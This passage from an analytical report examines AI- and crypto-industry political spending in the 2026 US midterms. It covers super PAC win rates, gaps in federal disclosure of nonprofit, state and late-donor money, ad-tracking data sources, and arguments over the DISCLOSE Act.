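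The network's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the sitting senator, Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". WIRED reported that the network's general-election money went mostly to safe seats, but the $4.8 million for Graham would be nearly half of the $10 million total. Unless some of Graham's money came before the general election, WIRED's description fits the number of seats better than the amount spent.

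Party explains these results at least as well as AI money does. Excluding California and safe seats, Gage lists 18 races in which at least one of the four groups took a side. The Republican lost 17 of them, and Ricketts won the other in Nebraska.

The perfect records of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Ten of the eleven entries on their target lists were Republicans, including Husted, who was on both, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. The exception was Gomez, a Democrat, but a single race is limited evidence.

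AI may still have influenced the Democratic wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links anger over data centres to Democratic victories. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 56% said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the issue could have swayed voters without these groups' ads.

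### Win rates and likely winners

The AI groups had an impressive record before November. *Bid to Buy* counted five wins out of five for their candidates in the 19 May primaries and four out of four in the Texas runoffs a week later. But one of the May winners was an incumbent who took 78% of the vote. In Oklahoma, American Mission and Defending Our Values both supported Kevin Hern, a strong favourite for a Senate nomination, so both could claim his win, although their networks wanted opposite things from Congress.

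A spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group spreads fairly small sums across races its candidates would win anyway. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing losers.

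If a group whose spending had no effect backed candidates in the same 92 races, it would win the 74 with favourites and, by chance, about half of the other 18. That makes 83 wins out of 92, or 90%, almost the same rate that Fairshake advertised.

White instead looks at competitive races, which *Election results* defines as those rated toss-ups or leaning towards one party. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, on the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve such races with a known winner. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

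Those sums are weak evidence about AI groups in particular. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reported that crypto supplied $170.5 million of the two industries' $250 million, and the industry spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. The AI networks had mostly avoided competitive general-election races, so they had far less money at stake in them.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", even though most of the Republicans it had backed had lost. Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and still had just over $20 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

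Spending on a safe candidate may still bring influence. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that candidates notice who spends on their behalf, and that lawmakers may fear angering an industry that will spend again. A win rate can't measure this influence. Votes on AI bills would be a better test, but they would also be hard to interpret because, according to Brian Roberts of the University of Texas, the groups mostly chose candidates who already agreed with them.

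## Spending that federal filings leave out or show late

At the end of August 2026, Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, had about $50 million in the bank. Leading the Future reported having $34 million in its last FEC filing before the election. A tracker built on the FEC's daily data could closely follow Leading the Future's spending but would show almost none of Build American AI's.

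### Issue ads by nonprofits

Groups must report issue ads to the FEC only if the ads run on television or radio and name a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. A group that spends more than $10,000 a year on such ads must report them within 24 hours. For the 2026 general election, the 60-day window opened on 4 September. The rule never covers ads on websites or streaming apps.

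The nonprofit One Nation, an ally of the Senate Leadership Fund, spent nearly $12 million on ads in seven states between early March and 10 May 2026. The ads thanked senators for some of their policy work and attacked potential opponents, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university group that studies political advertising. Ads that thank a senator seldom include an appeal to vote, so most of this money probably would not have appeared in a tracker of independent expenditures. Some of it may have been reportable under the exception, because several of the states held primaries that spring.

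The AI industry's issue ads can be even harder to find in federal records, because many don't name a politician. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on ads in its first few months, mainly to promote federal rather than state regulation. Its next big campaign defended data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group said it was focusing on issues rather than specific races for now.

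That distinction was slight in Ohio, where data centres were already an issue in the close Senate race between Jon Husted and Sherrod Brown, as Moore (2026) points out in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*. An ad about data-centre jobs could have helped the candidate friendlier to the industry, and the group could have run it just before the election without reporting it to the FEC.

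Moore also looked at the Data Center Coalition, a trade association that has set up advocacy groups in eight states under names like Virginia Connects. The groups' ads in five of those states had received nearly 54 million views on YouTube, or less than one view per resident, as the five states have about 75 million people. View counts don't show what the ads cost.

Online platforms' ad archives sometimes show spending that federal filings leave out or show late. Build American AI spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads that asked people to sign up as supporters, and the ads had 10 to 12 million views by early March, or about five cents a view, according to Google and Meta data in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Television stations must post orders for political ads, including many issue ads, in public files run by the Federal Communications Commission.

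Paid posts by influencers can be missing from all these records, since the money goes to the person posting and not to the platform. WIRED (2026) learned of one campaign promoting American AI because the marketing agency behind it invited WIRED's reporter to take part. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Most of the posts had no sign of a sponsor, though one was labelled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI.

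### Donors behind nonprofits

Each of the two main AI networks includes a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit that generally doesn't have to name its donors.

A small part of Build American AI's money is traceable because it came from a super PAC, Leading the Future, which gave it $5 million in 2025, NOTUS reported. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation (Koltai, 2026), reports that Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million by the eve of the election, including $40 million to its two party-specific super PACs. Even if the remaining $12 million had all gone to Build American AI, at least $38 million of the $50 million the group held in August would have come from elsewhere, and the group does not have to reveal where.

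Public First Action, on the other side, is just as hard to trace. It had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and the other $60 million or more came from donors most of whom the public can't identify. Sledge reports that a $1 million donation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is on the record because it went to a super PAC.

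FEC filings do show what Public First Action passed on to its three super PACs. Koltai's figures add up to $24.3 million, of which $15.4 million went to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Officially, none of this was Anthropic's money, because the company had barred the use of either of its gifts in races at any level, as Anthropic (2026) wrote when it announced the second gift in July. Most people had assumed the first gift would pay for election ads until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction.

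Even with the restriction, Anthropic's $40 million could have freed other donors' money for elections by covering the nonprofit's public education work. Outsiders can't tell how much it freed, if any, without the nonprofit's accounts.

Voluntary announcements like Anthropic's are the main public source on such donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few prominent executives and investors have given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. This total can include only gifts that somebody has disclosed or discovered, so it is best read as a minimum.

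### Who was paid in the end

A super PAC's filings can also fail to show who ends up with its money, because the payee it reports may be a company that hires others to do the work. In May, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were concealing the firms that did their work.

Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its disbursements, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, the payee on both of its Kevin Hern entries. The two companies were set up on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on ads, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Campaign Legal Center infers that established suppliers did the work and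 wanted to avoid publicity. That is plausible because the companies were supposedly providing such a broad range of services, but it remains an allegation. The super PACs deny wrongdoing, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026).

America PAC faces a similar complaint about 2024. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Musk Used Corporate Shell to Evade Federal Disclosure Rules* (2026) concerns more than $81 million in incentive payments that America PAC made through United States of America Inc., a company Musk controls. Public records list the amounts but not the recipients' names.

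This makes the payee column much less useful for working out which medium a payment bought and for spotting suppliers that also work for the candidate, but it doesn't affect the total a tracker shows for a race.

### State and local races

Groups that spend on candidates for governor or a state legislature report to state agencies, each with its own deadlines, forms and contribution limits. A national tracker of state spending would need dozens of data sources, some much slower than the FEC's.

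A federal tracker can miss large sums spent on state races, as in California. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) reported in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that technology interests had spent tens of millions of dollars on races there that could decide the future of AI regulation and data centres. Their analysis for the news site CalMatters found that these interests, including Google and Meta, had supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups spending on the state's legislative races.

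Meta focused on the states because lawmakers there were writing AI rules. Its largest group, the American Technology Excellence Project, was meant to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). In October, Anastasakos reported that Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million in its midterm fund (*Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, 2026). Counting Meta's contributions as spending would therefore have overstated its spending by at least $25 million.

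The amounts spent in individual states were often far smaller. For instance, a Meta-backed super PAC spent just over $1.2 million on the Texas state primaries, according to The Texas Tribune. But state legislative campaigns usually cost much less than races for Congress, so $1.2 million can pay for a lot of campaigning.

Federal reports sometimes show a transfer to a state group but not how that group spends the money. Axios reported that Leading the Future moved $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee. The transfer should appear as a disbursement in Leading the Future's regular FEC report, but readers have to search Florida's records to learn which candidates there benefited. A tracker limited to 24-hour and 48-hour notices would show neither the transfer nor the state spending.

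Build American AI also announced a new super PAC, Building the Future, to work in state and federal races. Anyone following it would need to check both state and federal records.

### Donors who become known after the vote

A super PAC names its donors only in its regular reports, which may be months apart. In 2026, a donor who gave on 15 October could go unnamed until 3 December, a month after the election, even if the super PAC spent the money on ads the week it arrived.

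In primaries, the wait for filings depends on where the election date falls in the reporting calendar, and a new group can time its spending accordingly. Lead Left PAC spent more than $2.4 million on ads in Democratic primaries and timed its activity to keep its donors hidden until after the votes. The Campaign Legal Center concedes that this timing is currently legal but argues that the group broke the law by hiding its suppliers. Press reports suggested that the money came from Republican-aligned groups that wanted weaker Democratic opponents in November. Democratic voters who saw the ads would probably have wanted to know that, but they could not have learned it from the filings before voting.

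Late money can also pass through a nonprofit, in which case even later filings don't name the original donors. A single nonprofit, formed only weeks earlier, provided at least $26 million to a group of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the midterms, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about the nonprofit. Musk's late gifts also didn't appear until December, but they were listed under his own name.

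Before a vote, little besides news reporting can fill this gap. A new super PAC's registration names its treasurer, and its spending notices name its payees. Lead Left's treasurer had set up one of the two companies the group paid, which showed that something was unusual about the group but not who had funded it.

### What the ads said, and to whom

One America PAC ad on Facebook showed Manny Rutinel, a Democratic House candidate in Colorado, holding a sign that called him a "Radical", beside a scowling Bernie Sanders and a hammer and sickle. Fine print near the bottom disclosed that the image had been edited and falsely appeared authentic. *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop* (Ecarma, 2026) links to the ad in Meta's archive. Schedule E would list the ad as an amount spent opposing Rutinel, without its audience or the number of people who saw it.

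Koltai used Google's Ads Transparency Center to study what the AI networks were telling voters. Anyone can use the archive to look up an advertiser and filter its ads by country, format, topic and date. The searches linked in the article cover political video ads shown in the United States between 1 January and 23 October 2026. Koltai analysed more than 300 video campaigns for or against candidates and used FEC records to trace the super PACs behind them to their funders.

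Money from the same source paid for opposite messages. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, promoted Ben McAdams in Utah as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm, American Mission, called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First Action's super PACs also ran ads that seemed friendly or hostile to Trump depending on which party's voters they targeted. The ads often didn't mention AI.

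The contradictions alone don't show that any particular ad was false, since a group that wants allies in both parties will naturally talk to each party's voters in their own terms. But they do show that a voter could watch an entire ad without learning what its funders wanted from Congress. The spending data can connect the two super PACs to one source of money, but it can't show that their messages clashed.

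The study covers only video on Google's services, mainly YouTube. It leaves out Facebook, broadcast television, mail and texts, as well as anything that first ran in the last ten days of the campaign. It also counts campaigns, so a small test ad has the same weight as one that millions of people saw. These limits hardly affect the finding about contradictory messages, which needs only a few clear examples, but they would matter much more for a claim about how often voters saw such ads.

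Ad archives vary by platform. Issue One's *Digital Disaster Report* (2019) found that each platform had its own rules on which ads were political and how much to reveal about them. IDJC's *Final 2024 Report* (2024) noted that Meta let approved organisations use its ad data but was not required to, and that TikTok, Google, YouTube and Snapchat could not be tracked in the same way. Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025) could cover only the four largest platforms with usable spending data (Meta, Google, Snap and X), so its total is a minimum.

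Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026) collects the industry's ads in one place. The version dated 5 June covered ten groups that were running ads. The library is meant to include nonprofits as well as super PACs, which is an advantage over anything built on Schedule E. But the project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, acknowledges that it is "unable to catalog all digital ads" and asks the public to send in any it has missed. An ad that isn't in the library may therefore still have run.

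Even with ad archives and libraries, researchers still have to watch many ads themselves. Ridout and Franz (2026) report in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that the Wesleyan Media Project's directors had identified almost 170 such ads by early October, with spending of about $80 million, or roughly $470,000 per ad. Many of the ads didn't disclose their use of AI, because state laws on the subject vary, and FEC forms have no field that would have identified them.

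### How AdImpact and Wesleyan count ads

AdImpact estimates what political ads cost in each medium. The Wesleyan Media Project breaks AdImpact's data down by office, type of sponsor and medium. Its May release covered $1.7 billion of advertising in races for Congress and governor since the start of 2025.

| Category | What it includes | Share of spending to 10 May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local broadcast | Ads on local television stations | 42% |
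| Connected TV | Streaming through televisions, set-top boxes and smart-TV apps | 29% |
| Digital | Meta, Google, Snapchat and X | 14% |
| Local cable | Ads on local cable systems | 12% |
| Other | National cable and broadcast networks, radio and satellite | 3% |

Whether an ad counts as streaming or digital depends largely on the screen it appears on. The project gives YouTube's smart-TV app as an example of connected TV, whereas an ad bought from Google for people's phones would count as digital. Google's archive doesn't make the same distinction, so adding its figures to AdImpact's connected TV total could count some YouTube ads twice.

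None of the Wesleyan data's categories include mail, texts or canvassing. The data could therefore help only with the ads in what WIRED describes as a tracker of "ads, mailers, and texts", and FEC filings remain the better source for the rest. A nonprofit's mailer that criticises a senator without urging a vote for or against them is about the hardest item to find, because it normally appears in neither set of data and no platform archives it.

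Schedule E filings and AdImpact's figures can't be matched line by line, even for television. A Schedule E line is a payment to a firm, which may cover making the ad and the firm's fee as well as several weeks of air time. AdImpact estimates only the cost of the air time. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two figures for American Mission's spending on Chris Gober's primary.

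The two sources also cover different advertisers. AdImpact counts ads by candidates and parties, which are not independent expenditures. The difference became more important in 2026, when the Supreme Court allowed parties to spend unlimited sums in coordination with their candidates. By mid-October, party committees had aired about $174 million of such ads, based on AdImpact figures in *The 2026 Political Ad Tally So Far* (Greenwood, 2026). A tracker of 24-hour and 48-hour notices would show none of this spending.

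AdImpact's data can also sometimes be earlier than the FEC's, because it counts reserved airtime separately from ads that have aired. In mid-October, Republican-aligned groups had aired nearly $750 million of ads in Senate general elections and had reserved another $200.5 million. Most of the reserved amount would not have been in FEC notices yet, because the filing deadline runs from the day an ad appears. But groups can cancel or move reservations, so the $200.5 million was planned rather than actual spending.

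Published totals for the midterms vary widely for similar reasons. Greenwood's headline figure of $3.8 billion covers only congressional races. Two weeks later, Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending for the cycle above $7 billion, and most of the difference probably comes from races for governor. Koltai cites more than $11 billion as super PAC spending, but a sum that large almost certainly covers political advertising of every kind.

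Candidates are entitled to lower television rates than outside groups, so Democrats, who relied more on their candidates' own money, got more air time per dollar than Republicans. Neither AdImpact's cost estimates nor the FEC's amounts directly measure how many ads voters saw.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure, and objections

The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules that make it easier to follow money from donor to ad, and better enforcement of the rules meant to keep outside spending truly independent of candidates. It considers both partial remedies. Its larger aim is to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit, which it traces to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision.

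*The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Whitehouse's office, describes a bill in Congress that would expand disclosure. Any organisation that spends more than $10,000 in elections would have to promptly disclose donors who gave it more than $10,000. Groups could no longer hide a donor by passing money through another organisation. Ads would have to identify the main funders of the group that paid for them. Some disclosure rules would also extend to online ads and to ads that promote or attack a candidate without expressly urging a vote.

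These rules would have required the Democratic super PACs to name the larger donors behind the $26 million, not just the new nonprofit. They would probably have covered One Nation's ads about senators too. But Build American AI could still have run ads defending data centres without naming its donors, as long as the ads didn't mention candidates, and states would still have set the rules for most spending on state candidates.

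Opponents mainly object that people have a right to support a cause in private. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights organisation's membership list. Members had lost jobs and faced violence when their names became known. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to name their major donors to the state. Donors to an unpopular cause today could face harassment or a boycott, and some would stop giving.

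Supporters reply that election spending is different because voters need to judge who is trying to persuade them. The Brennan Center, which supports the bill, points out that the Court agreed by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*. The same ruling allowed for exemptions where donors can show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. The California case concerned charities in general, not election ads, so it does not overturn the principle of donor disclosure in elections, though it may lead courts to examine more closely how broadly a law is written.

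The free-speech objection is strongest where the bill covers more than express calls to vote. A small environmental group that criticises a senator's vote on a pipeline may only want to change the senator's next vote, not influence the election. If it can't tell whether its ad "attacks" the senator, it may say nothing. A large group with good lawyers would have less trouble, so vague wording could mainly silence small groups that aren't trying to influence the election.

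Disclosure could also mislead. Someone who gave a nonprofit $20,000 for research could find their name attached to an attack ad they had never heard of. The bill would let groups pay for election spending from a separate fund and name only the donors to that fund. This would deal with most of the problem, provided the group can't quietly move money into the fund from its general account.

The Campaign Legal Center's larger aim is to limit spending itself. A more basic objection to this is that ads cost money, so a cap on independent spending also limits political speech. The cap could restrict unions and advocacy groups as well as AI companies. It would require either a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, and neither looks likely soon.

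Requiring super PACs to disclose their donors earlier would be a much smaller change. They already have to name them, so requiring the names with each 24-hour or 48-hour notice would expose almost nobody who could otherwise stay anonymous. The rule would add paperwork and do nothing about nonprofits, but it would have given voters a chance to learn who was behind Lead Left PAC before they voted.

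Under the rules in force in 2026, a reader who wanted a fuller picture had to combine several sources.

| Kind of spending | Does daily FEC data show it? | Where else to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ads, mail and texts urging a vote in a federal race | Yes, usually within days, once spending passes the reporting threshold | Regular FEC reports, for smaller sums and corrections |
| Nonprofit issue ads | Mostly no, apart from television and radio ads naming a candidate close to an election | AdImpact, platform archives and television stations' public files |
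| Issue mailers and texts | No | Recipients' own copies and press reports |
| Paid influencer posts | Rarely | Press investigations |
| Original donors behind a nonprofit | No | Donors' announcements, and FEC reports of super PACs that gave to it |
| Firms working under a super PAC's main supplier | Usually no | Complaints to the FEC and press reports |
| State and local races | No, though regular FEC reports list transfers from federal committees | State election agencies |
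| Donors to a new or late-funded super PAC | No | Regular FEC reports, often after the vote |
| Party ads coordinated with candidates | No | AdImpact, then regular FEC reports |
| Ads booked but not yet shown | Usually no | AdImpact's figures for reserved time |
| An online ad's content, audience and reach | No | Google's and Meta's archives, and the Tech Oversight Project's library for content |
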